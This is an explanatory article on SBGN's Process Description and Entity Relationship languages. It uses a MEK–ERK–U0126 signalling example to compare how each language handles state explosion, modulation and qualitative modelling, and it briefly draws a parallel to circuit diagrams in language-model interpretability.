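# The three languages of the Systems Biology Graphical Notation, and whether neural circuit diagrams need a similar split

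## What is SBGN, and what problem was it made to solve?

The Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) is a standard for diagrams of what molecules do inside cells. It consists of a limited set of symbols, each with a defined meaning, and rules for joining them. Biologists and modellers use it to draw metabolism, gene regulation and the chains of reactions that carry signals through a cell. SBGN has three languages, Process Description (PD), Entity Relationship (ER) and Activity Flow (AF), which each give a different view of the same biology. Work on the standard began in 2005, and the first version of all three languages came out in August 2009.

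Biologists use arrows in their diagrams to mean different things, and the designers of SBGN set out to fix that.

### Two kinases and a drug

Proteins are large molecules that cells build from chains of amino acids, and they do most of a cell's chemical work. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up a particular reaction without being changed by it. A kinase is an enzyme that attaches a phosphate group (a phosphorus atom with some oxygen around it) to another molecule, a process called phosphorylation. The phosphate usually comes from ATP, a small molecule that supplies cells with energy and becomes ADP when it loses a phosphate. Other enzymes, called phosphatases, remove phosphates. Gaining or losing a phosphate changes how a protein behaves, so phosphorylation works rather like a reversible switch.

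Two or more molecules can also bind without forming covalent bonds, the strong bonds that hold a single molecule together. Biologists call the result a complex, and its members can separate later. An inhibitor is a molecule that slows or stops the activity of another, as many drugs do.

In 2009, SBGN's designers compared their languages using an example with two kinases, MEK and ERK, and a drug called U0126. Both kinases belong to a signalling chain that starts when a molecule outside the cell, such as a growth factor, binds to a receptor on the cell's surface. The signal then passes through a protein called Ras and the kinases RAF, MEK and ERK in turn. ERK is a "mitogen-activated protein kinase", or MAPK, so the chain is also called the MAPK cascade. It plays a part in cell growth, movement and death, and many human cancers follow when its regulation fails, according to *A sensitive interactome-based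 approach to characterize drug activity in living human cells* (Kundlacz, Forcet and colleagues, 2026).

MEK phosphorylates ERK at two amino acids, a tyrosine and a threonine. ERK needs both phosphates before it can work as an enzyme, as Shvartsman, McFann and colleagues note in *Phase plane dynamics of ERK phosphorylation* (2023). Each site either has a phosphate or doesn't, so a protein with *q* such sites has 2^*q* possible forms. ERK has four: no phosphate, one on the tyrosine, one on the threonine, or one on each.

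How the reaction runs determines which of the four forms of ERK matter. Marsh, Dufresne and colleagues (2022), in *Algebra, Geometry and Topology of ERK Kinetics*, analyse a model in which MEK always phosphorylates the tyrosine first. MEK binds unphosphorylated ERK to form a complex and adds a phosphate to the tyrosine. It then either releases the ERK, which MEK can bind again later, or adds the second phosphate before releasing it. ERK with a phosphate on the threonine alone therefore never appears in this model.

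U0126 stops MEK from phosphorylating ERK. Researchers infer from similar drugs that it binds in a pocket of MEK next to the sites where ATP and ERK attach, without covering either. It also seems to weaken the binding between MEK and ERK. In live human cells, Kundlacz and colleagues measured a fluorescent signal that appears when ERK1 and MEK2 (one variant of each protein) come together, and U0126 reduced it by 60% on average.

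### The arrow problem

An informal diagram of this would have an arrow from MEK to ERK and a line from U0126 to MEK ending in a bar. A biologist reads the arrow as activation, but it could also mean that MEK turns into ERK, binds to it, or moves it to another part of the cell.

Before SBGN existed, Kitano, Matsuoka and colleagues found in *The Process Diagram* that one style of arrow in a typical drawing of the MAPK cascade could be read in three ways. The arrow from Ras to RAF looks like activation, but Ras helps RAF move to the cell's outer membrane, where two other kinases phosphorylate it. An arrow from a protein called RSK to RSK again looks like a protein activating itself, but it stands for RSK's move from the cytosol, the fluid of the cell, into the nucleus. Two arrows from ERK, one to RSK and one to a protein called c-Myc, stand for activation, but they could also show a complex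 called ERK splitting into two parts. Readers rule that out only because of what they already know about ERK, so the drawing works best for people who already know the pathway.

SBGN's designers also counted eight different meanings for the same symbol in one chart of how the protein cyclin helps to regulate cells. In the literature, they found nine different symbols for the same meaning. A reader who had learned the conventions of one paper could not safely apply them to the next.

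*The Systems Biology Graphical Notation* (Le Novère, 2009), a set of workshop slides, shows five published diagrams of the same pathway side by side. The simplest gives no direction of influence, order in time or mechanism. The next ones add direction, then the kind of effect, then some biochemistry. The most detailed uses the same arrow for transition, catalysis and inhibition. A fixed set of symbols would remove that ambiguity, but it would not settle which of the five to draw, because a map of who influences whom and a map of chemical reactions hold different information, and a reader may have good reason to want either.

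The designers chose these examples to make a case, so the examples don't show how common the fault is. Wright, Cardenas and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence in *Arrows in Biology*, which examined all 1,214 figures in an introductory biology textbook. Arrows appeared in 632 of them (52%), and an arrow's style had little to do with its meaning. The team then looked more closely at 230 arrows in a second textbook and found the same inconsistency. Undergraduates they interviewed found the arrows confusing, and in an online survey, few arrow styles had any inherent meaning to people who saw them without context. Introductory textbooks cover far more than molecular pathways, and a specialist would be confused less often than a student. But the specialist relies on background knowledge to read the arrows, which is what Kitano and colleagues had complained about.

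Software lacks this knowledge, so a program that reads a diagram to build a mathematical model, or to merge it with another diagram, cannot infer that one arrow means movement and another means activation. By the 2000s biologists had far more data than anyone could go through by hand, and they routinely used programs to interpret it.

### From private notations to a shared one

Earlier notations had tried to solve the same problem. In the late 1990s Kurt Kohn published Molecular Interaction Maps, with a set of symbols and a grammar for combining them. In 2003 Hiroaki Kitano, of the Systems Biology Institute in Tokyo, proposed a notation based on changes of state. Neither became the common standard. Kitano and colleagues partly blamed the lack of a program that could draw Kohn's maps efficiently, and also objected that the maps did not show the order of events in time. Le Novère gives a longer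 list of problems with the early notations, including Kitano's: loosely defined meanings, gaps in the biochemistry they covered, little software, and no wider community behind them.

The last item on that list shaped how SBGN began. Several of its founders had worked on SBML, a file format for computer models of biochemical systems, and had learned from that work that a standard rarely takes hold unless someone deliberately works to build agreement among its users. Kitano initiated the project. Nicolas Le Novère of the European Bioinformatics Institute and Michael Hucka of the California Institute of Technology coordinated it, according to *Launch of the first standard graphical notation for biology* (2009), a press release that reports 30 collaborating laboratories. The first workshop on the SBGN calendar was in Tokyo in February 2006. At a "spec-a-thon" in Heidelberg in March 2007, a smaller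 group worked through a rough draft of the rules. An elected international board of editors now maintains the standard, according to *The Systems Biology Graphical Notation* by Touré, Mazein and colleagues.

SBGN's founders took electronics as a model. An engineer can rebuild a circuit from its schematic alone, which Le Novère attributed to a set of fewer than 70 basic symbols with simple shapes and to the backing of manufacturers, publishers and teachers. The comparison is limited because a resistor stays the same while current runs through it, whereas the protein ERK gains and loses phosphates as it works and can do different things in each form. Electrical schematics are therefore little help in deciding whether to draw ERK as one symbol or a separate one for each of its four forms.

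### What carries meaning on a map

The founders ranked their design principles roughly by importance. First, the notation had to be free for anyone to use, with no intellectual property restrictions. Second, its symbols and grammar had to be consistent and unambiguous. Next, it had to cover the common biological objects and interactions, and then to use few enough symbols that people could learn them. The symbols also had to be easy to tell apart. Large diagrams had to be divisible into modules, and software had to be able to generate diagrams from mathematical models. Some of these principles conflict a little, since wider coverage tends to require more symbols. In 2009 Le Novère counted 32 symbols in PD and 21 in ER. *Design considerations for representing systems biology information* describes the hope that people would be able to read a PD map quickly, without a legend.

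An SBGN map is one diagram in one of the three languages. It can be described as a graph, which is a set of nodes with lines, or edges, between them. A node can stand for a protein or a reaction, for example. An arc is an edge with a direction. A glyph is a symbol with a fixed meaning, and the term covers node shapes, the kinds of arc, and the small marks that decorate a node.

A map's meaning depends on which glyphs it contains and how they connect. Moving the nodes around, recolouring them or thickening the lines doesn't change it. Enclosure does matter. A glyph inside a compartment's outline stands for molecules in that part of the cell, and calcium in one compartment is a separate item from calcium in another. Colour and line thickness carry no meaning because photocopying loses colours, shrinking a figure hides the difference between thick and thin or solid and dashed lines, and line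 widths are hard to draw consistently by hand. Authors can still use colour to guide the eye, as long as the map means the same without it.

An SBGN Level is a stage in the development of the standard. The founders planned to develop each language in steps because they did not expect to design a perfect notation at the first try, and they feared that one big enough to cover everything would put newcomers off. Each Level is a set of features that the community considers sufficient for a reasonable range of tasks. Less urgent features that people cannot agree on are left for later. Smaller revisions within a Level have version numbers, such as Level 1 Version 2.1 of PD, which Balci, Rougny and colleagues (2026) set out in *Systems biology graphical notation*. A map that was valid under an older version should stay valid under a newer one. The Level does not indicate how abstract a map is, since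 all three languages are at Level 1 even though PD maps can show far more chemistry than AF maps.

### The same choice in language models

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It converts text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from earlier ones. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. For example, one feature seems to respond at the ends of plural noun subjects. A circuit is a set of connected features or other components that together carry out a computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines a circuit in much the same way.

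Arrows have also been a problem in diagrams of neural networks. *An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams* (Marshall, Freitas and Jay, 2025) found that published diagrams of network architecture had few conventions and that readers struggled with the ambiguity. Architecture diagrams show how the parts of a system fit together, not what a trained model computes, so we can only suspect that circuit diagrams have the same problem.

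The choice of what to show carries over more directly to neural circuits. A person drawing ERK can show each of its forms, the rules that govern its two sites, or only that MEK turns it on. A person drawing a circuit can show the features that were active on one input, as an attribution graph does, or how features can affect each other whatever the input. They can also merge features into groups and name each group for its function. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this grouping by clustering features by functional role and having a language model describe each cluster. A few named clusters are much easier to understand than a page of separate features, but a reader who sees only the names cannot tell which features in a cluster produced its effect.

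## What does a Process Description map show, and what does it leave out?

A Process Description (PD) map shows how molecules change from one form into another and what speeds those changes up or slows them down. As in textbook drawings of metabolism, some molecules go into a reaction, others come out, and an enzyme acts on the reaction from the side. PD maps show signalling proteins such as ERK in the same way.

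### Pools and processes

Most nodes on a PD map are entity pools, which are collections of molecules of the same kind and state, treated as interchangeable. All the unphosphorylated ERK in the cytosol is one example. Whoever draws the map chooses how finely to divide the molecules. Under the specification by Balci and colleagues, a pool can hold every copy of a protein or only the copies in one form.

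A node's shape shows the kind of molecule. A rounded rectangle is a macromolecule such as a protein, a circle is a simple chemical such as ATP, and a rectangle with its corners cut off is a complex. Other shapes represent genetic material, groups of identical units, and outside influences such as light. A circle with a line through it, called the empty set, stands for whatever lies outside the map. To show a cell making a protein, a mapmaker can start from the empty set instead of drawing every amino acid.

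State variables are small labels on the border of a node. Each has a value and a name. For example, "P@T286" means a phosphate on the threonine at position 286. A variable with no value can stand for a site without a phosphate. State variables can also record other properties, such as whether a channel is open or closed.

Process nodes, usually small squares, show how pools change. A plain line, the consumption arc, runs to the node from each pool the process uses up, and a line with a filled arrowhead, the production arc, runs from the node to each pool it makes. A filled circle in place of the square means molecules are binding into a complex, and two concentric circles mean a complex is coming apart. A square with two slashes stands for steps the author has left out, and one with a question mark stands for a process that may not exist.

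Molecules can also affect a process without the process using them up. PD has five modulation arcs for this:

| Arc | End of the line | Effect on the process |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Empty arrowhead | Speeds it up |
| Catalysis | Empty circle | Speeds it up by lowering the energy needed to start the reaction |
| Inhibition | Bar | Slows it down |
| Necessary stimulation | Bar, then empty arrowhead | Makes it possible at all |
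| Modulation | Empty diamond | Changes it in an unknown or unspecified direction |

Calcium, for example, can leave its store inside the cell only through a channel called the IP3 receptor, so the receptor gets a necessary stimulation arc. Nicotine gets a modulation arc, drawn with a diamond, because high concentrations open its receptor while low ones can make the receptor less sensitive without opening it.

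In a large map, the same pool may appear more than once, and each copy then has a shaded band called a clone marker along the bottom. ATP and ADP often need one because they take part in so many reactions. Balci and colleagues advise authors to clone sparingly, since copies break up the network and give the reader more nodes to match. An author can also move part of the map to another page and leave a box called a submap in its place.

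### What may connect to what

Modulation arcs end on processes, and consumption and production arcs always have a process at one end. None of them can join two pools directly, so PD has no equivalent of the informal arrow from MEK to ERK. The mapmaker has to draw the process that changes ERK and then choose an arc from MEK to that process, which removes the ambiguity that Kitano and colleagues found in the MAPK drawing.

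Every process except a phenotype has an input side and an output side, which should balance chemically. A phenotype is an outcome, such as muscle contraction, and receives only modulation arcs. A process can have at most one catalysis arc. Balci and colleagues take catalysis to imply that the exact mechanism is known, so two enzymes that each catalyse the same conversion need two process nodes. A process can also have at most one necessary stimulation, because with two a reader couldn't tell whether the process needs both or just one. To show two, the mapmaker must combine them with an AND or OR node.

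A reversible process has production arcs on both sides. If a molecule affects only one direction, the author has to draw the two directions as separate processes. SBGN's *Process Description FAQs* show an example where this wasn't done, in which two chemicals modulate one reversible reaction and readers can't tell which direction each chemical affects.

### MEK, ERK and U0126 as a PD map

The ERK nodes have two state variables, Y for the tyrosine and T for the threonine. A full map has a separate pool for each of ERK's four forms, marked with P@Y, P@T, both or neither. Under SBGN's "once a variable, always a variable" rule, every ERK node must show both variables, even next to a process that changes only one.

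Four processes connect these pools. Two start from unphosphorylated ERK, one adding a phosphate to the tyrosine and the other to the threonine. The other two start from the singly phosphorylated forms and add the missing phosphate. Each process also turns an ATP into an ADP and has a catalysis arc from MEK. Phosphatases would add four more processes in the opposite direction.

The drug, U0126, appears elsewhere on the map, where it binds MEK in an association process to form a complex. The map has no inhibition arc, so a reader has to work out that U0126 is an inhibitor from the four catalysis arcs. All of them start from the pool of free MEK and none from the complex, which means that MEK bound to U0126 can no longer phosphorylate ERK.

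An author could make the effect more obvious by drawing an inhibition arc from U0126 to each of the four phosphorylation processes, since a process can have an inhibitor as well as a catalyst. However, the map would then no longer show how the drug produces that effect.

The catalysis arcs also leave out whether MEK releases ERK between adding the first and second phosphates. In Marsh and colleagues' model, MEK can either release ERK or stay bound. To show the difference, an author has to replace the arcs with binding and release steps and add a pool for each complex of MEK and ERK. The specification's own sample map of the MAPK cascade is less detailed. It has only three ERK pools, because its single state variable gives the number of phosphates and ignores which site they are on.

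### The combinatorial explosion

Four pools are easy to draw, but the number doubles with every extra site, so a protein with *n* sites needs 2^*n* pools. Each process that adds a single phosphate is defined by the site that gains it (*n* options) and the states of the other sites (2^(*n*−1) options), so there are *n* × 2^(*n*−1) such processes.

| Protein | Sites | Pools | Processes that add one phosphate |
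|---|---|---|---|
| ERK | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| EGFR, a growth factor receptor | 9 | 512 | 2,304 |
| A protein with ten sites | 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| p53, a tumour suppressor | 27 | 134,217,728 | 1,811,939,328 |

The numbers of sites for EGFR and p53 come from *Rule-based spatial modeling with diffusing, geometrically constrained molecules*.

Binding makes the map even larger, because a complex can have every combination of its members' states. If two proteins have three sites each, each protein has 8 states and their complex has 8 × 8 = 64, so the map needs 8 + 8 + 64 = 80 pools. Binding requires 64 association processes, one for each pair of states. Adding phosphates one at a time requires another 12 processes for each free protein and 192 for the complex, for a total of 280 processes, not counting dissociation or dephosphorylation.

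If the phosphates make no difference to whether the two proteins bind, all 64 association processes repeat the same fact. Kolczyk, Samaga and colleagues (2012), in *The Process-Interaction-Model*, describe the same redundancy in mathematical models, where a modeller has to enter one binding reaction several times with identical rate constants and can easily make the copies inconsistent. They also note that if other molecules can bind at each site, the number of states rises from 2^*n* to 3^*n*. Ten sites would then give 59,049 states.

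Authors draw only the states they think matter, not all 134 million pools for p53. Many of the omitted states may never occur in a cell, like ERK with a phosphate on the threonine alone in Marsh and colleagues' model. But an author may have evidence that an omitted state doesn't matter or may be guessing, and a reader can't tell which from the map.

An author can't draw one pool in PD for "ERK with a phosphate on the tyrosine, whatever the state of the threonine", because each state variable must have a definite value, and "any" and "A or B" are not allowed. Balci and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some processes hard to represent, because there are too many states to list, and they leave the problem to a future Level.

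In the meantime, authors can use plain labels in place of state variables. For example, a node labeled "ERK-YP" can leave out the threonine. However, neither a reader nor a program can then infer from the notation that "YP" means a phosphate.

The equivalence operator reduces repetition more systematically. It joins several specific pools into a general one, so the author can draw a shared process once. Balci and colleagues use it for three forms of hydroxycholesterol that set off the same chain of events, which they would otherwise have to draw three times. However, a map must not show the same process for both the general pool and one of its specific pools. If it shows the phosphorylation of MAPK, defined as ERK1 or ERK2, and also that of ERK1, it contains the same process twice and is invalid. The operator therefore works best when the variants behave alike throughout a pathway. It helps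 less with signalling proteins, whose sites often matter in one process and not in the next.

Modellers who face the same problem often write reaction rules instead. According to *Rules railroad*, each rule is a template that includes only the features a reaction depends on and applies to every molecule that fits. ER also avoids the explosion by using independent rules.

### Strength, place and quantity

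Some facts are hard to show on a PD map even when a protein has few sites. Suppose a receptor catalyses a reaction slowly by itself and quickly once a hormone has bound to it. The free receptor and the complex are different pools, and a process can have only one catalyst, so the author draws the reaction twice. Both versions have the same catalysis arc, so the map doesn't show that one is faster. SBGN's designers recognised in 2009 that PD could show the complex forming but could not express its greater activity without extra markup. An author can attach a note, but notes are not part of the map's formal meaning.

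PD assigns each pool to exactly one compartment, which doesn't suit a receptor that spans the cell membrane. The author may draw the receptor across the boundary, but formally it still belongs to one side. Compartments cannot change, so if two merge, the author has to draw new ones and show every pool moving into them. PD also cannot make a voltage depend on the difference in an ion's concentration across a membrane.

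The largest omission is quantity. Loewe, Moodie and Hillston (2009), in *Quantifying the implicit process flow abstraction in SBGN-PD diagrams with Bio-PEPA*, compare a PD map to a system of water tanks. The pools are tanks, the processes are pumps that move water between them, and the modulation arcs are the electronics that control the pumps. The map shows how these parts connect, but not how full the tanks are or how fast the pumps run. The only explicit number in PD is stoichiometry, the proportions in which a process uses up and produces molecules.

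To run a simulation, Loewe and colleagues had to add a starting number of molecules for every pool and a formula for how readily each process happens. Modulation arcs usually needed parameters too, and each input to an AND or OR node needed a threshold above which it counts as "on". Their software could then turn a map into a working model, which they used to estimate how long the MAPK cascade takes to switch on. The speed of the cascade depended on numbers that aren't in the map.

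### Turning a map into a model without numbers

Biologists often don't have those numbers. *Qualitative dynamics semantics for SBGN process description* (Rougny, Froidevaux and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes how a PD map could behave over time if every pool is either present or absent and every process is either running or not. A process can start once all its inputs are present and its modulators allow it. Its products then appear, after which its inputs may or may not disappear, because the map doesn't show whether any would be left over. Only one thing changes at a time, and when several changes are possible, the model includes each as a possible next step.

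They had to drop some of PD to do this, including stoichiometry, the NOT operator and the diamond-ended arc. They also had to decide what happens when one process has both a stimulator and an inhibitor. They chose a permissive rule, which requires all the necessary stimulations to be active and either at least one stimulator to be present or at least one inhibitor to be absent.

Lobski and Montacute (2026), in *Modulation-Reaction Networks*, took their inspiration from PD and chose a stricter rule, under which a reaction needs at least one activator and no inhibitors. Balci and colleagues describe modulation differently again. In the specification, a process has a basal rate, which stimulators multiply upwards and inhibitors multiply downwards. For a process with one stimulator and one inhibitor, the three readings compare as follows:

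| Stimulator | Inhibitor | Permissive rule | Strict rule | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Can run | Runs | Faster than basal |
| Present | Present | Can run | Doesn't run | Depends on their strengths |
| Absent | Absent | Can run | Doesn't run | Basal rate |
| Absent | Present | Can't run | Doesn't run | Slower than basal |

The same drawing fits both yes-or-no rules, yet they disagree in half the cases. An author can remove this ambiguity by joining the modulators with logical operators, but only if they know how the modulators interact.

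The map also doesn't show whether the drug U0126 stops ERK phosphorylation. Under Rougny and colleagues' basic scheme, MEK can still be present after some of it has bound the drug, which makes sense if there is more MEK than U0126. The model therefore includes some runs in which ERK phosphorylation stops and others in which it continues.

Their second, stricter scheme groups the different forms of one molecule into a "story", in which only one form can be present at a time. If free MEK and the MEK–U0126 complex make up a story, then binding removes the free MEK, and no new phosphorylation can start until the complex dissociates. But a pool can belong to only one story. If the modeller groups the complex with U0126 instead, free MEK can persist and the inhibition is again uncertain. Rougny and colleagues faced the same choice in a map of ERK activation, where they could build a story around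 a receptor or around the proteins that bind to it, but not both.

Stories make models much smaller. On a small map in which a protein can either gain a phosphate or bind a partner, the basic scheme gave 88 possible states of the whole system, and using stories reduced this to 11. With stories, however, all copies of a molecule have to change together, whereas a real cell can contain several forms of ERK at once.

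Rougny and colleagues then tried both schemes on a published 222-node map of the proteins that control the cell cycle, the series of phases in which a cell grows, copies its DNA and divides. If the map captured the order of the phases, blocking one phase should make the next unreachable. For most phases, the next one could still be reached. When the team added the effects of the protein E2F1 on the production of four major regulators, most of the correct order appeared. One version of the published map had links from proteins to genes, but the team had left them out because they weren't valid PD. Those links also didn't show which form of E2F1 acts on the genes, so the team had to make an assumption.

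The test showed that a detailed map can look complete and still fail to account for a basic fact about the system. The reason for this failure is less clear. The permissive rule allows every sequence of events that a stricter rule would allow, plus others, so it could have produced some of the wrong orders. Rougny and colleagues also suggest that reaction speeds, which a PD map doesn't contain, might enforce the right order.

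## What does an Entity Relationship map show, and what does it leave out?

An Entity Relationship (ER) map shows how molecules can affect each other, without listing every form they can take. Each kind of molecule normally appears once, so the map has one node for ERK where a PD map has four. Independent rules connect the nodes and show what can happen to the molecules and what makes it more or less likely. ER developed from Kohn's Molecular Interaction Maps. Sorokin, Le Novère and colleagues (2015) set out its current version, Level 1 Version 2, in *Systems Biology Graphical Notation: Entity Relationship language*.

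### Entities, statements and influences

An entity is a kind of thing that can exist, such as a protein, a gene or calcium. All entities are drawn as rounded rectangles because the same rules apply to all of them. An entity stands for a set of separate molecules that may differ from each other, whereas a PD pool acts as a single whole. An entity can have state variables on its border, as in PD. In ER these usually just name a site, and the possible values appear in separate small shapes outside the entity.

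A statement is something that can be true or false. One kind, an interaction, is a line with a harpoon-shaped arrowhead at each end. It means that any molecule of one entity can interact with molecules of the other, usually by binding. Another kind, an assignment, is an arrow from a value to a state variable. For example, an arrow from "P" to "T306" means the threonine at position 306 can gain a phosphate. Phenotypes, such as the strengthening of a connection between nerve cells, are also statements.

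A statement expresses only a possibility. An outcome, drawn as a black dot on the statement's line, represents the cases in which the statement is true. On an interaction between A and B, the dot stands for every complex in which A and B are bound to each other. On the assignment of a phosphate, it stands for every molecule with that phosphate, whether free or in a complex and whatever the state of its other sites. State variables in PD can't express this.

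An influence is an arc from an entity or an outcome to a statement or to another influence. In the specification's first example, entity A has a state variable called "var", an arrow assigns "value 1" to it, and a line joins A to entity B. An arc runs from a dot on the assignment to the line between A and B. Read aloud, the map consists of three rules:

1. A can interact with B.
2. The variable "var" of A can take the value 1.
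3. If "var" has the value 1, A and B are more likely to interact.

Each rule is independent of the others. If a new experiment refuted the third, the map's author could delete its arc and leave the other two unchanged. Sorokin and colleagues suggest thinking of each rule as the conclusion of one experiment.

ER has six main kinds of influence, each with an exact meaning. In this table, E is the source of the arc and R is the statement or influence at its end:

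| Influence | End of the line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Modulation | Empty diamond | If E exists, R becomes stronger or weaker |
| Stimulation | Empty arrowhead | If E exists, R becomes stronger or more likely |
| Necessary stimulation | Bar, then empty arrowhead | R happens only if E exists |
| Absolute stimulation | Double empty arrowhead | If E exists, R always happens |
| Inhibition | Bar | If E exists, R becomes weaker or less likely |
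| Absolute inhibition | Double bar | If E exists, R never happens |

Necessary stimulation means that R implies E, while absolute stimulation means that E implies R. Oxygen, for instance, is necessary for a fire but doesn't start one. Plain stimulation is weaker than either, since R can happen without E and can fail to happen with it. The language has no separate arc for catalysis, so an enzyme that speeds up a reaction gets a stimulation arc.

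ER can also show that binding makes a protein more active, which PD can't, because influences in ER can start from outcomes. SBGN's *Entity Relationship FAQs* explain how to draw this. The mapmaker gives the protein a state variable called "state", assigns it the value "active", and draws a stimulation arc to that assignment from the outcome, a dot on the binding interaction.

### MEK, ERK and U0126 as an ER map

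An ER map of the running example has three entities. ERK has two state variables, Y and T, and the rest of the map consists of rules:

1. ERK's tyrosine can gain a phosphate.
2. ERK's threonine can gain a phosphate.
3. If MEK exists, rule 1 is more likely to take effect.
4. If MEK exists, rule 2 is more likely to take effect.
5. U0126 can bind to MEK.
6. If U0126 has bound to MEK, rule 3 never applies.
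7. If U0126 has bound to MEK, rule 4 never applies.

Rules 1 and 2 are assignments, 3 and 4 are stimulations, 5 is an interaction, and 6 and 7 are absolute inhibitions that end on the stimulation arcs. The map therefore shows the drug's effect, whereas a reader of a PD map has to infer it.

These rules don't require the tyrosine to gain its phosphate first, as it does in Marsh and colleagues' model. To add that requirement, the map's author draws a necessary stimulation from a dot on the tyrosine's assignment to the threonine's assignment. ERK also needs both phosphates to work as an enzyme. If the author adds a protein that ERK phosphorylates, they can connect a dot on each assignment to an AND node and draw a necessary stimulation from there.

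A map can show a phosphatase removing a phosphate by including a second value, "noP", and having the phosphatase stimulate its assignment. This is better than drawing an inhibition arc from the phosphatase to the assignment of "P", which is misleading according to SBGN because preventing a phosphate from attaching is different from removing one. The lines from "P" and "noP" meet before they reach the variable, which means a site can have only one of the two values at a time.

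### Why the map stays small

A PD map of two proteins that bind each other, with three phosphorylation sites each, needs 80 pools and 280 processes. The ER map needs two entities, six assignments and one interaction. Adding a single kinase that phosphorylates all six sites takes one more entity and six stimulation arcs. If a phosphate on one of the sites helps the proteins bind, the map needs one more arc. A fourth site on one protein would add one assignment to the ER map, but would increase the PD map from 80 pools to 152.

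Le Novère (2009), in *The Entity Relationships of SBGN*, draws the receptor EGFR with 12 sites as a single node, whereas a Process Description (PD) map would need 4,096 pools.

The saving depends on the sites being mostly independent. Sometimes a combination of states matters. *A detailed molecular network map and model of the NLRP3 inflammasome* maps a protein complex involved in inflammation. In that map, the kinase AKT can phosphorylate one site on NLRP3 only if AKT has bound to a certain lipid and either has phosphates at two of its own sites or has bound an activating drug. A few AND and OR nodes can express that. But if every combination of a protein's *n* sites had a different effect, an ER map would need a rule for each of the 2^*n* combinations and would be no smaller than a PD map.

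It is hard to tell how often combinations matter, because experiments rarely test them. Tiger, Krause and colleagues (2012) point out in *A framework for mapping, visualisation and automatic model creation of signal-transduction networks* that most experiments study a reaction between two molecules and record little about the molecules' other sites or partners. A mapmaker can turn such a result directly into an ER rule, but to put it on a PD map, they must decide, often by guessing, which fully specified forms of the molecules took part.

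ER has a different weakness here, which is that a missing arc can mean either that researchers looked for an effect and found none or that nobody has looked. This follows from what Sorokin and colleagues call the "open world" assumption, that everything on a map is independent unless an arc connects it. When Tiger and colleagues reviewed the literature on the MAP kinase network in yeast, they tabulated whether each molecular state affects each reaction that its molecules take part in. They used separate symbols for "no effect" and "unknown", and most of the possible effects were unknown.

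### The same molecule or another one

Rules 6 and 7 in the ERK example have a flaw. In ER, a condition is true when at least one molecule meets it. Read literally, the rules therefore mean that a single MEK molecule with U0126 attached would stop every other MEK molecule from acting. Adding the label "cis" to both inhibition arcs fixes this, because it means that the MEK attached to the drug is the same molecule that would otherwise phosphorylate ERK. The label "trans" refers to different molecules of the same kind.

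Sorokin and colleagues use both labels in their main example, a map of the kinase CaMKII. This protein helps produce long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections (synapses) between nerve cells. A change in voltage across the cell membrane makes calcium appear inside the cell. The calcium binds to a protein called calmodulin, which then binds to CaMKII.

A CaMKII molecule can fold on itself, and two CaMKII molecules can pair up. Since CaMKII appears only once on the map, both interactions are lines from CaMKII back to itself, labelled "cis" for folding and "trans" for pairing. An absolute inhibition shows that a folded molecule cannot phosphorylate other molecules. Calmodulin inhibits the folding, which leaves the kinase able to phosphorylate them.

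CaMKII also gains a phosphate on threonine 286, but only from another CaMKII molecule. The map shows this as a necessary stimulation, labelled "trans", from CaMKII to the assignment that represents the phosphorylation. The phosphate then keeps the enzyme permanently active. A phosphate on threonine 306 instead makes CaMKII insensitive to calmodulin. Active CaMKII phosphorylates glutamate receptors, which makes them more likely to move into the synapse and strengthen it.

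On an interaction, the label "cis" or "trans" describes the molecules that interact. On an influence that ends on an assignment, it compares the source of the influence with the molecule whose variable changes. On an influence that ends on another influence, it compares the two sources. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that the results can be difficult to grasp. Even with these labels, an author generally can't show whether several rules about CaMKII apply to the same molecule or to different ones.

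### Asking "what if?"

Readers can trace the effects of a change by following the rules in an ER map. Suppose a researcher removes calmodulin from the nerve cell. CaMKII then folds more readily, and folded molecules can't phosphorylate the glutamate receptors. Fewer receptors move into the synapse, so long-term potentiation becomes less likely. However, CaMKII molecules that already have a phosphate on threonine 286 stay active. The map shows the direction of each change but not its size. As in PD, the author would have to add numbers to find out how much weaker the synapse becomes.

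Sorokin and colleagues also count how many kinds of molecule and complex a map allows, using a receptor tyrosine kinase, the family of receptors that includes EGFR. A growth factor binds to the receptor, which lets two receptors pair up. Pairing helps to activate the kinase part of each receptor, and the active kinase phosphorylates two tyrosines. The map has three assignments, two interactions and four influences. Three variables with two values each give a receptor 2^3 = 8 states. If a researcher blocks one of the tyrosines, 4 states remain, and if the kinase can never become active, Sorokin and colleagues count only 1:

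| Molecule or complex | Number, if a receptor has *s* states | Nothing blocked (*s* = 8) | One tyrosine blocked (*s* = 4) | Kinase blocked (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single receptor | *s* | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Single receptor with growth factor | *s* | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Pair without growth factor | *s*(*s* + 1)/2 | 36 | 10 | 1 |
| Pair with one growth factor | *s*^2 | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| Pair with two growth factors | *s*(*s* + 1)/2 | 36 | 10 | 1 |
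| Free growth factor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 153 | 45 | 6 |

Pairs without any growth factor are possible even though the receptors need it to pair up, because the growth factor can leave afterwards.

The last column shows why the exact meanings of the arcs matter. The total of 6 assumes that the tyrosines can't gain phosphates without an active kinase, as a necessary stimulation would mean. With plain stimulation, they could still gain phosphates without one, but less often. A receptor would then have four states even with its kinase blocked, and the total would be 45.

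Sorokin and colleagues also expect that people could use formal logic to check a map for contradictions, because its rules have a precise if-then form. For example, if one molecule always causes a reaction and another always prevents it, the two rules contradict each other whenever both molecules are present.

### What independence costs

Independent rules work badly when two things have to happen together. Suppose an enzyme C turns molecule A into molecule B. In PD this is a single process. ER uses a special state variable called existence, which can be true or false. C stimulates two assignments, one that makes A's existence false and one that makes B's existence true.

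This map is wrong if it uses two separate stimulation arcs, because the rules are independent. B could appear while A remains, or A could disappear without B replacing it. Version 2 therefore added an arc that starts at C and splits into one branch for each assignment, to show that both changes happen at the same time.

The split arc fixes the timing but makes a simple reaction complicated to draw. Each conversion needs two existence variables, two assignments and a branching arc, and the map still shows A disappearing and B appearing rather than A becoming B. PD is much more convenient for a metabolic pathway, which is a long series of these conversions.

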